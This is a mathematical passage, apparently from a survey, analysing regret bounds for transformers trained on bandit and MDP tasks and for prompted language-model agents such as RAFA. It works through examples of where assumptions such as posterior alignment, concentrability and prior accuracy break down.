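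The ratio is a little smaller for Thompson sampling, because it randomises while it is uncertain. In the earlier example with two tasks, payoffs of 0.8 and 0.2, and uniformly random training data, the ratio is 1 after one round, 1.36 after two and about 179 after ten, compared with a maximum of 1,024 for two arms and ten rounds. But as the sampler settles on one arm, the ratio nearly doubles with each further round.

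This is consistent with the exact-fit results, in which the way the data were collected made no difference, because those results assume unlimited data. *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) makes the same assumption when it proves that one ideal decision rule minimises the expected loss under every rule for collecting data. For that minimiser to be unique, the data must also cover every relevant history. With unlimited data, a history with probability one in ten million still appears infinitely often. With 100,000 random trajectories, the chance that any of them starts with a given sequence of ten pulls is about 1%, so the network has to generalise from similar histories.

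In a bandit, such guesses can be good. The posterior depends only on how often the agent has pulled each arm and the rewards it received from that arm, so many different sequences lead to the same action probabilities. The distribution ratio ignores this overlap and treats every sequence as separate. An experiment by Lin, Bai and Mei fits that explanation. They trained a network on five-armed bandits with optimal-action labels, drawing a share $\alpha$ of the data from Thompson sampling and the rest from uniform pulls, with $\alpha$ equal to 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1. Regret increased with the ratio, but even with purely uniform data the network tracked Thompson sampling for about the first 30 rounds, which is better than the theory predicts.

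The choice of random data also matters. For their bandits, Lee and colleagues drew random action frequencies for each record and added extra weight to one random arm, instead of pulling arms uniformly. This makes long runs on a single arm much more common in the training data, and an agent produces similar runs once it has settled on one.

### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

To turn the theorem into regret bounds, Lin, Bai and Mei have to show that $\varepsilon_{\text{real}}$ can be small for transformers. They do this by writing down weights that carry out known algorithms. With

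$$E=T^2\sqrt{\log(\mathcal{N}_\Theta T/\delta)/n},$$

the results are these, where $\tilde{O}$ omits logarithmic factors:

| Target | Setting | Layers | Bayesian regret of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | Linear bandit of dimension $d$ | $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{T})$ | $O(d\sqrt{T}\log T+E)$ |
| Thompson sampling | The same, with a Gaussian prior | $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{T})$ | $O(d\sqrt{T}\log(Td)+\sqrt{\mathcal{R}}\,E)$ |
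| UCB-VI | MDP with $K$ episodes of $H$ steps | $2H+8$ | $\tilde{O}(H^2\sqrt{SAK}+H^3S^2A+E)$ |

The rows for LinUCB and UCB-VI assume algorithm distillation, so $\mathcal{R}=1$ there. The row for Thompson sampling assumes optimal actions as labels.

LinUCB estimates the unknown reward vector $w$ by ridge regression, which minimises $\sum_j(r_j-\langle a_j,w\rangle)^2+\lambda\|w\|^2$ over past rounds, and then picks the arm with the highest estimate plus a margin for uncertainty. The gradient also involves a sum over past rounds, which an attention layer can compute, so one layer can carry out one step of gradient descent. An accurate answer takes about $\sqrt{T}$ layers with accelerated gradient descent, which carries momentum from step to step, compared with about $T$ for ordinary gradient descent. Because a transformer outputs probabilities, it samples from a sharply peaked distribution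 instead of taking LinUCB's strict maximum. Thompson sampling also requires the square root of a matrix, which the construction approximates by a ratio of polynomials. UCB-VI plans backwards through the estimated MDP with a bonus for rarely tried actions, so the network's depth grows with episode length.

None of this shows that training finds such weights. Theorem 6 assumes that training finds the transformer with the highest likelihood in the whole class, which gradient-based training isn't guaranteed to do. At $T=200$, the LinUCB construction would need several hundred layers for the regression alone, but the network that matched LinUCB had eight, so it must have learned something else. The constructed weights also approximate their target on all admissible inputs, whereas Lin, Bai and Mei noticed in early experiments that their trained networks generalised poorly to shifted reward distributions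 and longer runs.

Training the class that contains the construction also takes a very large number of trajectories, $n$. For LinUCB, $\log\mathcal{N}_\Theta$ is of order $T^{3.5}d^2A^3$, so the imitation term drops to the size of LinUCB's regret only when $n$ is of order $T^{6.5}A^3$. With ten arms and 200 rounds, this is about $10^{18}$ trajectories.

### Training on the model's own histories

Adding trajectories from the target algorithm to the training data directly lowers the distribution ratio. If a share $\alpha$ of the trajectories comes from the target, every trajectory is at least $\alpha$ times as likely in the data as under the target, so $\mathcal{R}\le1/\alpha$ for any horizon. With $\alpha=0.1$, this replaces $5^T$ with 10. However, this requires already being able to run the target, and transformers are often trained because exact posterior sampling is too hard to compute.

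Wang and colleagues use the model's own trajectories instead. They point out that the ratio can grow exponentially in $T$ and make the bound vacuous. Their procedure has two phases:

1. For the first 50 of 130 training iterations, a fixed rule collects the histories.
2. From then on, the fixed rule supplies a share $\kappa=1/3$ of the histories, and the current model generates the rest in newly drawn tasks. The labels are always the optimal actions.

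The model thus learns the right action for the histories that its own mistakes produce. Let $f$ be the fixed rule, $\tilde\theta$ the parameters that generated the data and $\hat\theta$ the final parameters. Proposition 3.2 bounds the model's expected prediction loss on its own histories by the loss on the training data, plus terms that shrink with more data, plus a mismatch term of order

$$\kappa\,T\,W(f,\hat\theta)+(1-\kappa)\,T\,W(\tilde\theta,\hat\theta).$$

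Here $W$ is the average Wasserstein distance between the data that two collectors produce, roughly how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Late in training $\tilde\theta$ is close to $\hat\theta$, so the second part is small. The first part remains however much data there is, and with $\kappa=1/3$ the mixing removes only two thirds of it. So the proposition replaces an exponential factor with a linear one, but for prediction loss, which must still be converted into regret.

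Because the model now influences its own training data, training could oscillate. Wang and colleagues argue that a rich enough class avoids this, since the ideal rule is the same for every source of data. They saw no oscillation in practice, and they report that mixing improved training compared with 130 iterations on the fixed rule alone. Over 100 rounds, their transformers had lower regret than the standard algorithms in bandit, linear bandit, pricing and stock-ordering problems. The standard algorithms weren't pretrained on the task distribution, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing.

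Imitation error can even help when the ideal rule explores too little. This can happen with continuous choices such as prices, where training with squared loss leads to the posterior mean of the best action, a rule that doesn't randomise. For a prior with $k$ possible tasks, Wang and colleagues prove a regret bound of order

$$\Delta_{\text{exploit}}\,T+\frac{\log k}{\Delta_{\text{explore}}},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{exploit}}$ limits the reward that the model's deviation from the ideal rule costs per round, and $\Delta_{\text{explore}}$ is the least evidence that each of its actions yields about which task it is in. If both are proportional to the size of the deviation, a deviation of order $T^{-1/2}$ gives regret of order $\sqrt{T}$. But nothing in training steers the error towards that size, or towards informative actions.

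### Weaker data and weaker labels

Optimal labels are often unavailable. Lin, Bai and Mei also cover labels that estimate the best action from the full trajectory. If the distribution of the estimates is within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$ from the true posterior, the bracket in the theorem gains a term $\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}}$. The factor $T^2\sqrt{\mathcal{R}}$ multiplies this term too, so $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$ must be of order $T^{-3}$ even when $\mathcal{R}=1$.

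*Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes its labels from successive checkpoints of an ordinary learning algorithm and adds to each recorded step an estimate of how well its checkpoint performs. Without the estimate, the history doesn't identify the checkpoint, so the reduced expert averages over the possible ones. The estimate narrows the set of checkpoints in that average, but the method then requires a value estimate for each step.

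*From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (Lin, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) trains a transformer without action labels to predict the total future reward of each action given the whole history. The training target is the observed reward plus the transformer's own highest prediction for the next step, as in Q-learning. In a new task, the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. Because the predictions depend on the history, they can in principle include the later benefit of information that an action reveals, so the ideal version of this agent is not a posterior sampler.

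In a linear bandit with ten arms and 200 rounds, this method beat a transformer trained to copy the recorded actions, both on data from random pulls and on data from LinUCB. Copying random pulls is a very weak baseline, and the comparison did not include a transformer trained on optimal actions. The guarantee also has a coverage problem. Its main statistical term is of order $\sqrt{L}\,T^2n^{-1/4}$, where $1/L$ is the smallest positive probability of any combination of history and action in the data. With uniform data on five arms, each sequence of ten pulls has probability at most $5^{-10}$, so $L$ is at least $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, as before. Lin, Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that $L$ may be large when there are many possible histories, and they call the factor $T^2$ a conservative upper bound that they don't know how to improve under the same assumptions.

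A model can also be trained to minimise its regret directly. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a proof that, with enough training trajectories, the average regret of such a model approaches zero in new tasks. For a single layer of linear attention, the best possible weights implement Follow-the-Regularized-Leader, a classical algorithm with the same kind of guarantee. Like the constructions above, this result describes the global optimum of training.

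### What one can measure in a real model

For a small model trained on simulated tasks, $T$ and $n$ are known and the architecture gives an upper bound on $\log\mathcal{N}_\Theta$. Nobody can observe $\varepsilon_{\text{real}}$ directly, because it depends on the best transformer in the class, which training may not have found. The distribution ratio can be computed when the action probabilities of both algorithms are known. Estimating it by simulation is unreliable because a few rare trajectories with huge ratios dominate the average. The constant $c$ has no stated value.

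One can often avoid all of these terms by running Thompson sampling on fresh tasks and comparing its action probabilities with the model's after every history. If $e_t$ is the average total variation distance in round $t$, the chain argument bounds the extra regret by $\sum_t e_t(T-t+1)$, with no covering number or distribution ratio. Thompson sampling must generate the histories, because each link of the chain follows the target up to the round in question. But anyone who can simulate the tasks can also measure the model's regret on them directly, so comparing probabilities is mainly useful for finding the rounds in which the model departs from the sampler.

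Most of these quantities have no definite value for a prompted language model. Its pretraining text has no specified context algorithm or expert, so there is no reduced expert to measure imitation error against and no ratio to compute.

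## Regret proofs for language models that plan before they act

The proofs so far concern transformers trained on decision tasks. A prompted agent, meaning a general-purpose language model that acts on a task described in its prompt, has had no such training, so those proofs give no reason to treat its choice of action as a draw from a posterior. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Reason for Future, Act for Now*, ask the language model what will happen if the agent takes a given action, which is closer to ordinary prediction than choosing an action is. A separate planning step then chooses the action. They call the method RAFA and prove that under certain assumptions its Bayesian regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$ in the number of steps $T$.

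### The RAFA loop

At every step the agent does the following:

1. It puts its memory buffer, a record of past states, actions and rewards, into the prompt.
2. Learning prompts turn the language model into a simulator. One copy predicts the next state after an action, and another estimates the future reward. The weights stay fixed, so these predictions can improve only because the buffer grows.
3. A planning prompt asks for several candidate actions. The agent simulates each of them, asks for new candidates in the predicted states, and so builds a tree of possible futures. It keeps the branch with the highest estimated reward.
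4. It carries out only the first action of that branch and discards the rest.
5. It adds the real outcome to the buffer and plans again from the state it has reached.

A switching condition determines when new buffer entries are added to the prompts. Until it is met, the agent plans with an older copy of the buffer, so its policy doesn't change with every small piece of new information. The condition is an unexpected reward in one of the experiments, and in the theory it is a drop of more than $\log 2$, or one bit, in the entropy of the posterior over environments.

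### Posterior alignment and planning error

The environment in the proofs is an MDP that never resets. A reward $t$ steps ahead counts with weight $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma<1$. Write $\theta$ for the unknown environment, drawn from a prior, and $D$ for the memory buffer. The central assumption, posterior alignment, is that for every buffer, state and action

$$P_{\text{LLM}}(s',r\mid D,s,a)=\int P_\theta(s',r\mid s,a)\,P(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta.$$

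This is the exact-fit assumption again, now applied to predictions about the environment. Proposition 5.4 follows from it by exchanging the order of two averages. For any value function $V$,

$$r_{\text{LLM}}(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{LLM}}[V(s')]=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P(\cdot\mid D)}\big[r_\theta(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\theta[V(s')]\big].$$

Statisticians call such a posterior-weighted average Bayesian model averaging. So the claim that the language model performs Bayesian model averaging restates the assumption, and the proposition adds no evidence for it.

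Liu and colleagues do offer some evidence that predictions improve as the prompt grows. In one test, a bandit has 100 arms, one of which gives as its reward the index of the best arm. Given records of earlier bandits with the same informative arm, GPT-4 could find the best arm after six examples. Llama 2 also became more accurate at tasks such as naming antonyms with more examples. Equality with the posterior for every possible buffer is a far stronger claim, since almost any reasonable estimator improves with data.

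The planner may make errors of its own. Liu and colleagues call it $\epsilon$-optimal if its action values $Q$ satisfy

$$\big|Q(s,a)-r(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big|\le\epsilon$$

for all states and actions, where $V(s)$ is the highest $Q$ in state $s$ and the agent takes the action that attains it. A planner that works backwards from a finite horizon meets this condition if it looks far enough ahead. With $\gamma=0.9$, rewards between 0 and 1 and $\epsilon=0.01$, their formula asks for 68 steps.

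The proof also needs a regularity assumption on the task, which is that the information the agent expects from any action shrinks by at most a fixed factor, $4\eta$, as long as the posterior entropy has fallen by no more than one bit. This way, an agent loses little by planning with a slightly outdated buffer.

### How the concentrability coefficient enters

Theorem 5.7 bounds the Bayesian regret of the basic loop by

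$$O\left(\frac{(\kappa+1)L\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[H_0-H_T]}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{T}+\frac{\epsilon\,T}{1-\gamma}+\frac{L\,\mathbb{E}[H_0-H_T]}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

Here $L$ is an upper limit on reward plus future value, and $H_0-H_T$ is the fall in posterior entropy over the run, so good prior knowledge lowers the bound as it did for bandits. The middle term is linear in $T$ unless the planning error $\epsilon$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, which is about 0.01 for 10,000 steps. The displayed bound omits a factor $\sqrt{\eta}$ that appears in the proof. For linear models with $d$ parameters, where $\eta$ grows almost in proportion to $d$, the bound is of order $(\kappa+1)\sqrt{d^3T}/(1-\gamma)$ up to logarithmic factors.

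Liu and colleagues define regret in an unusual way. At each step, they compare the discounted value of the best policy with that of the agent's current policy, both starting from the agent's current state. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 per step until it falls into an inescapable trap that gives no reward. With $\gamma=0.9$, the step into the trap adds about 10 to the regret, and every later step adds zero because no policy could earn any reward from there. Yet over 10,000 steps, the agent could lose close to 10,000 in reward. Since the environment never resets, the theorem gives little assurance against irreversible mistakes.

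The coefficient $\kappa$ comes from the way the proof splits the regret at each step. Let $V_t$ be the value that the planner predicts for its own policy $\pi_t$. Then

$$V^*-V^{\pi_t}=\big(V_t-V^{\pi_t}\big)+\big(V^*-V_t\big).$$

The bracket with $V_t-V^{\pi_t}$ measures how much the planner overestimates the value of the policy it is about to follow. This overestimate depends on prediction errors at the states and actions the agent visits, and visiting them produces data that reduce those errors. The information-gain argument from the bandit proofs bounds the sum of these errors.

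The bracket with $V^*-V_t$ measures how far the planner underrates the best policy. It depends on prediction errors where the *optimal* policy would go, and the agent may never go there. To bound these errors the proof has to relate them to errors on the agent's own path. Write $e_t(s,a)$ for the error in the predicted reward plus discounted future value, and $\nu^*$ for the distribution of states that the optimal policy visits from $s_t$. The concentrability assumption is that

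$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\nu^*(\cdot\mid s_t)}\big[e_t(s,\pi^*(s))^2\big]}{e_t(s_t,a_t)^2}\right]\le\kappa^2\,T$$

for some finite $\kappa$. In words, accurate predictions on the agent's path must imply fairly accurate predictions on the optimal path. An agent that avoids the good part of the environment violates this, so the assumption rules out the main way in which a non-exploring agent fails.

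### An arm that the mean planner never tries

Proposition 5.4 makes the basic version of RAFA a posterior-mean planner. It plans in the average of all environments, weighted by the posterior. Take a bandit in which a known arm always pays 0.5. Another arm always pays 0.9 with prior probability 0.4, or always 0.1 with probability 0.6. Its expected payment is

$$0.4\times0.9+0.6\times0.1=0.42.$$

The mean planner compares 0.42 with 0.5 and takes the known arm forever, as the greedy agent does with the safe arm. The other arm is good with probability 0.4, in which case the planner loses 0.4 per round, so its expected loss is 0.16 per round. Both the predictions and the planning are exactly right. The prediction error is zero on the agent's path, but 0.48 on the optimal path whenever the other arm is good. The ratio in the concentrability assumption is then infinite, and Theorem 5.7 gives no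 bound.

Posterior sampling draws the good version of the arm with probability 0.4 in each round until it has tried the arm once. If the arm is good, the agent takes the known arm 1.5 times on average before that, and loses 0.4 each time. If the arm is bad, the agent loses 0.4 on a single trial. The total expected loss over an unlimited horizon is

$$0.4\times(1.5\times0.4)+0.6\times0.4=0.48.$$

The mean planner has lost as much after three rounds.

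### Two variants without the coefficient

Theorem 5.10 covers a version of RAFA that plans in one environment $\theta_k$ drawn from the posterior. Its bound is the one above without the factor $\kappa+1$. The true and sampled environments have the same optimal value in expectation, by the identity behind the 2013 theorem of Osband and colleagues. The planner's $V_t$ differs from the sampled environment's optimal value by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, so $V^*-V_t$ is no larger than this planning error in expectation. The remaining regret comes from overestimating the value of the agent's own policy, and the agent collects data on that policy as it acts.

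Theorem 5.8 reaches the same rate by explicit exploration. It adds to each predicted reward a bonus

$$\Gamma(s,a)=\sqrt{2}\,L\sqrt{I(\theta;(s',r)\mid D)},$$

where $I$ is the information that the action's outcome is expected to give about the environment. The bonus is large enough to cancel any underrating of the optimal policy. But a language model doesn't output this information gain, and someone would have to compute it from a posterior that no one can inspect.

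The example also shows a weakness in the theoretical switching rule. The initial entropy is 0.673 nats, but a switch requires a drop of $\log 2\approx0.693$, so the rule can never trigger one. The sampling version of RAFA would draw one environment at the start and keep it, even after seeing the other arm return 0.1. It would lose 0.192 per round forever, more than the mean planner loses. This doesn't contradict Theorem 5.10, because a single pull that reveals everything violates the regularity assumption. But the figure of 0.48 requires an agent that updates after each new arm it tries.

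### Where the sample would come from

Liu and colleagues assume (Assumption 5.9) that there is a sampling procedure that maps the buffer to an environment with the same distribution as the true one, given that buffer. They suggest approximating this procedure with the bootstrap, by drawing entries from the buffer at random with replacement, prompting the language model with the resampled buffer, and planning with its predictions. They point out that the bootstrap distribution approaches the posterior as the data grow.

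That limit helps little with an option the agent has never tried. In the two-arm example, the buffer is empty at first and later holds only payments of 0.5 from the known arm. Every resampled buffer is also empty or holds only those payments, so an exactly aligned model still predicts 0.42 for the other arm, and the bootstrapped agent never tries it. The uncertainty about that arm comes from the prior, while resampling reproduces the uncertainty that comes from noisy data.

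Sampling the predicted reward instead of averaging it would work in this example, since the model would output 0.9 in 40% of cases, but it fails when rewards are noisy. If one arm is known to pay 0.6 and another to pay 1 or 0 with equal probability, an agent that compares sampled rewards picks the worse arm half the time, however much it has learned. Posterior sampling requires sampling a whole environment, which some later agents do through separate model calls.

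Posterior alignment itself can be relaxed at a price. Liu and colleagues consider a model that best fits $N$ pretraining examples, each taken from a recorded interaction with a task drawn from the prior. The fit is over a finite class $\mathcal{F}$ that contains the exact predictor. Apart from factors of $1/(1-\gamma)$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ their proof adds a term of order

$$\zeta\,L\,T\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

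to Theorem 5.7. The coefficient $\zeta$ limits how much more often the agent's path or the optimal path produces a given buffer, state and action than the pretraining data do. For any fixed model the term is linear in $T$, and $N$ has to grow like $\zeta^2T$ to keep it at $\sqrt{T}$. Like the distribution ratio, $\zeta$ has no known value for a prompted model.

### How much exploration RAFA's tests required

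Liu and colleagues tested RAFA on four text-based tasks with models that are now several generations old. In the Game of 24, a player must use arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. With GPT-4, RAFA solved 93% of the puzzles. Tree of Thoughts, which searches over partial solutions, solved 81%, and Reflexion, which revises its answers after written feedback, solved 21%. With GPT-3.5, RAFA solved 46%, Tree of Thoughts 17% and Reflexion 16%. On ALFWorld's 134 simulated household tasks, RAFA with a GPT-3 model succeeded in 99.25%, compared with 92.54% for Reflexion. RAFA also outperformed the comparison methods at stacking blocks in BlocksWorld with Vicuna, a small open model.

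In Tic-Tac-Toe, the agent moved second against GPT-4 and won 10% of games at $T=1$, 50% at $T=5$ and all of them at $T=7$. Liu and colleagues say the second player is bound to lose, but correct play by both sides leads to a draw. The result still shows an agent adapting to a flawed opponent.

These are clear gains, but none of the tasks resembles the two-arm example. An agent needs deliberate exploration when it underrates an option and has a tolerable alternative. If it *overrates* an option, it will try that option and learn from the outcome. In the Game of 24, the model's mistakes come from overrating. It proposes a formula that uses the same number twice, the environment rejects it, and the rejection enters the buffer. The rules of arithmetic are known, and there is no modest reward the agent could settle for. The difficulty in BlocksWorld is planning the moves. ALFWorld does involve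 searching for objects, but an agent that always looks in the most likely place will move on when that place is empty.

According to the main text, the experiments used the basic loop with tree search, without a bonus or a sampling step. They therefore support combining feedback with planning but don't test the exploration theorems. Later experiments on bandits, where exploration matters, found that prompted models often explore too little.

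### Planner, Actor and Reporter

*From Words to Actions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that a language-model agent can fail for lack of exploration, and fixes this problem with forced exploration. The agent has three parts. The Planner, a language model, breaks a task into subgoals such as "grasp the teapot" and "lift the teapot". The Actor carries out each subgoal with skills it learned beforehand. The Reporter describes the resulting state in words so the Planner can choose the next subgoal. The Planner doesn't know the physical environment or the Actor's abilities. A variable $z$ from a finite set $\mathcal{Z}$ represents both.

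The assumed pretraining data resemble those of the decision-pretrained transformer, with optimal subgoals from an expert who knows $z$ as the labels. If the model fits these data exactly, Proposition 4.2 gives its distribution over subgoals $g$ as

$$\pi_{\text{LLM}}(g\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_{z\in\mathcal{Z}}P(z\mid\text{prompt})\,\pi_z^*(g\mid\text{current episode}).$$

He et al. call this Bayesian aggregated imitation learning. At every step, the model draws a new expert from the posterior and uses that expert's subgoal, so it would wander in the corridor described earlier, as the simplified decision-pretrained transformer does.

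Sampling cured the mean planner, but it isn't enough here. Proposition 4.3 states that for any number of episodes $T$ there are an environment and a value of $z$ for which a Planner that always follows the language model has regret of at least

$$0.5\,T\Big(1-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{Z}|}\Big)^T.$$

The factor with the exponent is the probability that $T$ uniform draws from $|\mathcal{Z}|$ options all miss a particular one. With 100 episodes, the bound is about 18 for 100 candidates and about 0.001 for 10. The regret is linear only if the number of candidates grows with the number of episodes, which He and colleagues acknowledge by setting $|\mathcal{Z}|=T$. The bound is for one unlucky environment, so it is compatible with the theorems about Bayesian regret.

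A more practical problem is that experts who know $z$ never need to gather information. Suppose one of 100 arms, each equally likely, gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. An extra arm also gives 0 but shows which arm has the reward. No expert ever pulls it, so the mixture gives it probability zero. The agent instead tries the ordinary arms one by one and incurs an average regret of 49.5 before it finds the right one, whereas pulling the extra arm once would have limited the regret to 1.

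The repair is an $\epsilon$-mixture (this $\epsilon$ is a probability, unrelated to RAFA's planning error). At the start of each episode, with probability $\epsilon$, the Planner follows a separate exploration policy until the episode ends. Otherwise it follows the language model. The exploration policy must be able to tell any two values of $z$ apart: the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of the difference between two distributions, must be at least $\eta$ between the histories they produce. (This $\eta$ is also unrelated to the one in RAFA.) Let $c$ be the largest ratio between the prior probabilities of two candidates, and $H$ the number of steps in an episode. With

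$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{H\log(c\,|\mathcal{Z}|\sqrt{T})}{T\eta}},$$

Theorem 4.6 bounds the regret by

$$\tilde{O}\Big(H^{3/2}\sqrt{\tfrac{T}{\eta}\log(c\,|\mathcal{Z}|\sqrt{T})}\Big)$$

for every $z$ in $\mathcal{Z}$. That is a worst-case guarantee over the candidates, stronger than the Bayesian bound of Lee and colleagues. Its size is the cost of the exploration itself: about $\epsilon T$ episodes, each losing at most $H$. Meanwhile the exploratory episodes supply evidence that drives down the posterior probability of the wrong candidates.

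In the 100-arm example, $\eta$ is 1 if the exploration policy is to pull the informative arm. Over 10,000 rounds, the recipe explores about 3% of the time and loses about 300, six times the average loss of the agent that simply tries the arms. The recipe keeps exploring at a fixed rate long after the best arm is known. The bigger problem is finding an exploration policy that distinguishes all the candidates, because nobody has a list of them for an open-ended task.

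With imperfect pretraining, the regret bound gains a term of order $H^2T\Delta$, where $\Delta$ combines the errors of the language model and the Reporter. The language model's error is multiplied by a coverage constant, which limits how much more likely a prompt is in use than in pretraining. The added term is linear in $T$ for a fixed model, like the corresponding term for RAFA. He et al. also analyse a Planner that, like RAFA, uses the language model to predict observations, and they keep the $\epsilon$-mixture in that case.

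### The same assumption in 2026

Researchers still prove guarantees by assuming posterior alignment. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, use a language model to plan the recovery of computer networks after cyberattacks. At each stage, the model proposes three actions and predicts how long recovery would take after each. If the predictions are close together, the system picks the action with the shortest predicted time. If they differ too much, it gets feedback on the action it would have picked, for instance by testing it in a replica of the network, then adds the feedback to the prompt and tries again.

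For the regret analysis, Hammar and colleagues assume that the agent selects each action with the posterior probability that it is optimal, and that feedback is an unbiased numerical reward. Selection is therefore Thompson sampling by assumption. They then apply a standard result that the Bayesian regret is at most $C\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|K\ln K}$ for $|\mathcal{A}|$ possible actions and $K$ rounds of feedback.

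The system's actual selection rule makes the assumption hard to satisfy. Suppose that in the two-arm example, the model's three proposals are independent draws from the posterior, and the system picks the one with the best predicted payment. It then tries the uncertain arm only if all three proposals are for that arm, which happens with probability $0.4^3=0.064$, compared with 0.4 under Thompson sampling. The rule still finds the better arm eventually, but its expected total loss rises from 0.48 to about 2.6. The experiments also used written explanations as feedback, whereas the theorem requires a number.

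Across 25 incidents, the system needed 12.02 actions on average to recover, compared with 16.21 for the next best model, though its own language model had been fine-tuned for the task. Measured regret levelled off after eight rounds of feedback, but as with the decision-pretrained transformer, this doesn't show that the model samples from a posterior. Hammar and colleagues also prove a limit on how often the system acts when its chosen action would be useless or harmful. That result relies on calibration with 100 example cases and doesn't need posterior alignment.

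## How the guarantees weaken when the prior or the posterior is wrong

Most of the bounds so far limit Bayesian regret, but a user has one particular task, or a mixture of tasks that may look quite unlike the pretraining data. For a single environment with prior probability $p$, the bound has to be divided by $p$, because regret is never negative and one environment can't contribute more than the whole average. At $p=0$ nothing is left of it. The factor $C$ that Lee and colleagues have in their bound for decision-pretrained transformers comes from the same step. No task is more than $C$ times as likely in testing as in training, so

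$$\sum_M\rho_{\text{test}}(M)\,\mathrm{Reg}_M(T)\le C\sum_M\rho(M)\,\mathrm{Reg}_M(T).$$

For a user who only ever has the environment $M$, $C$ is $1/p$.

In their main bandit experiment, with five arms and 500 rounds, the rate $\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|T}$ is 50, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound is $C$ times this rate, so once $C$ exceeds 10 it is larger than 500, the most any agent can lose. Any single environment with a prior probability below 10% has a $C$ above 10, so the bound gives no information about it. With more rounds, the bound $C\sqrt{5T}$ falls below $T$ only after $5C^2$ rounds, which is 5 million for $C=1{,}000$.

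$C$ can be large even for ordinary tasks. If all five mean rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 in training but between 0.5 and 1 in a user's tasks, the density doubles for each arm, and $C=2^5=32$. A trained model may still do well on such tasks, but the theorem doesn't imply that it will.

### The price of a confident prior

Dividing by $p$ is a crude step. *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) gives the exact order of the worst-case regret in the smallest nontrivial case, with two arms and two possible environments. If the true environment has prior probability $p$, the regret of Thompson sampling is at most of order $\sqrt{T/p}$, which improves to $\sqrt{(1-p)T}$ when $p$ is close to 1. Both bounds have matching lower bounds. The upper bounds assume that no single reward can change the odds between the environments by more than a fixed factor.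 Over 10,000 rounds, $\sqrt{T}$ is 100. Ignoring constant factors, the bound is 10 if the prior puts 99% on the true environment and 1,000 if it puts 99% on the wrong one.

The lower bound for a poor prior comes from an example with two arms and two possible environments. Arm 2 pays 1 with probability 0.5 in both environments. Arm 1 pays 1 with probability $0.5+\Delta$ in the true environment and $0.5-\Delta$ in the other. Only pulls of arm 1 help distinguish the environments, and Thompson sampling pulls it with probability equal to the current posterior probability of the true environment. If the prior probability $p$ of the true environment is 0.01, Thompson sampling starts by pulling arm 1 about once every hundred rounds. Liu and Li choose $\Delta=1/\sqrt{8pT}$, about 0.035 for $T=10{,}000$ rounds, which makes the evidence arrive too slowly to help for much of the run. A continuous-time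 approximation gives an average regret of roughly 290, compared with a maximum of 354. With $p=0.5$ and the same $\Delta$, it gives about 18.

Their proof of the upper bound rests on a neat fact about exact updating. Let $p_t$ be the posterior probability of the true environment in round $t$. In that environment,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[1/p_{t+1}\mid D_t\big]=1/p_t,$$

whatever the agent does. It follows that $p_t$ ever falls from $p$ to a lower value $b$ with probability at most $b/p$. A fall from 1% to 0.1%, for example, has a probability of at most 10%. So as long as the updates are exact, a poor prior mostly makes learning slow and seldom makes the agent more wrong than it was at the start.

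Thompson sampling shares this sensitivity with EXP4, a non-Bayesian algorithm that starts with a weight for each candidate. Liu and Li show that EXP4's bound depends on those initial weights in the same way, up to logarithmic factors, and conjecture that no algorithm does better.

### Why broad priors escape this

Thompson sampling can have a good worst-case regret bound even when the prior gives the true environment very little probability. With Gaussian or Beta priors and bounded rewards, its regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$ in any fixed environment, a 2013 result by Agrawal and Goyal that *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke, 2019) cites. This seems to conflict with Liu and Li's $\sqrt{T/p}$ bound, where $p$ is the prior probability of the true environment, because that bound can be much larger. For example, suppose a bandit has five arms and each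 mean reward is one of 100 values. A uniform prior gives each of the $10^{10}$ environments a probability of $10^{-10}$, so $\sqrt{T/p}$ is 100,000 times $\sqrt{T}$.

Liu and Li point out that their lower bounds assume no structure among the environments. Under a uniform prior on separate arms, however, a pull of arm 3 gives evidence about arm 3 in all $10^{10}$ environments. Environments with nearly the same means also call for nearly the same actions, so the agent doesn't need to identify the exact one. An agent may therefore still do well when $p$ is tiny.

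A pretrained model's prior may not be uniform. For instance, if the first arm was best in nearly all the training tasks, the learned prior would be much closer to Liu and Li's confident prior than to a uniform one.

### A prior that is slightly wrong

Over a very long run, it is enough for the prior to give the true environment some positive probability. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, studied short runs, in which the agent has little time to correct its prior. They compare Thompson sampling with the right prior $\rho$ to Thompson sampling with a wrong prior $\rho'$, when tasks come from $\rho$. If $\varepsilon$ is the total variation distance between the priors and the mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected total rewards differ by at most

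$$2T^2\varepsilon.$$

The proof resembles the chain argument for compounding imitation error:

1. Averaged over histories, the two posteriors in any round are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. Bayes' rule can magnify a difference between priors after some histories, but those histories are rare enough to keep the average small.
2. Thompson sampling draws its action from the posterior, so the action probabilities are also at most $2\varepsilon$ apart on average.
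3. Over $T$ rounds, the two runs therefore diverge with probability at most $2\varepsilon T$, and a divergence costs at most $T$.

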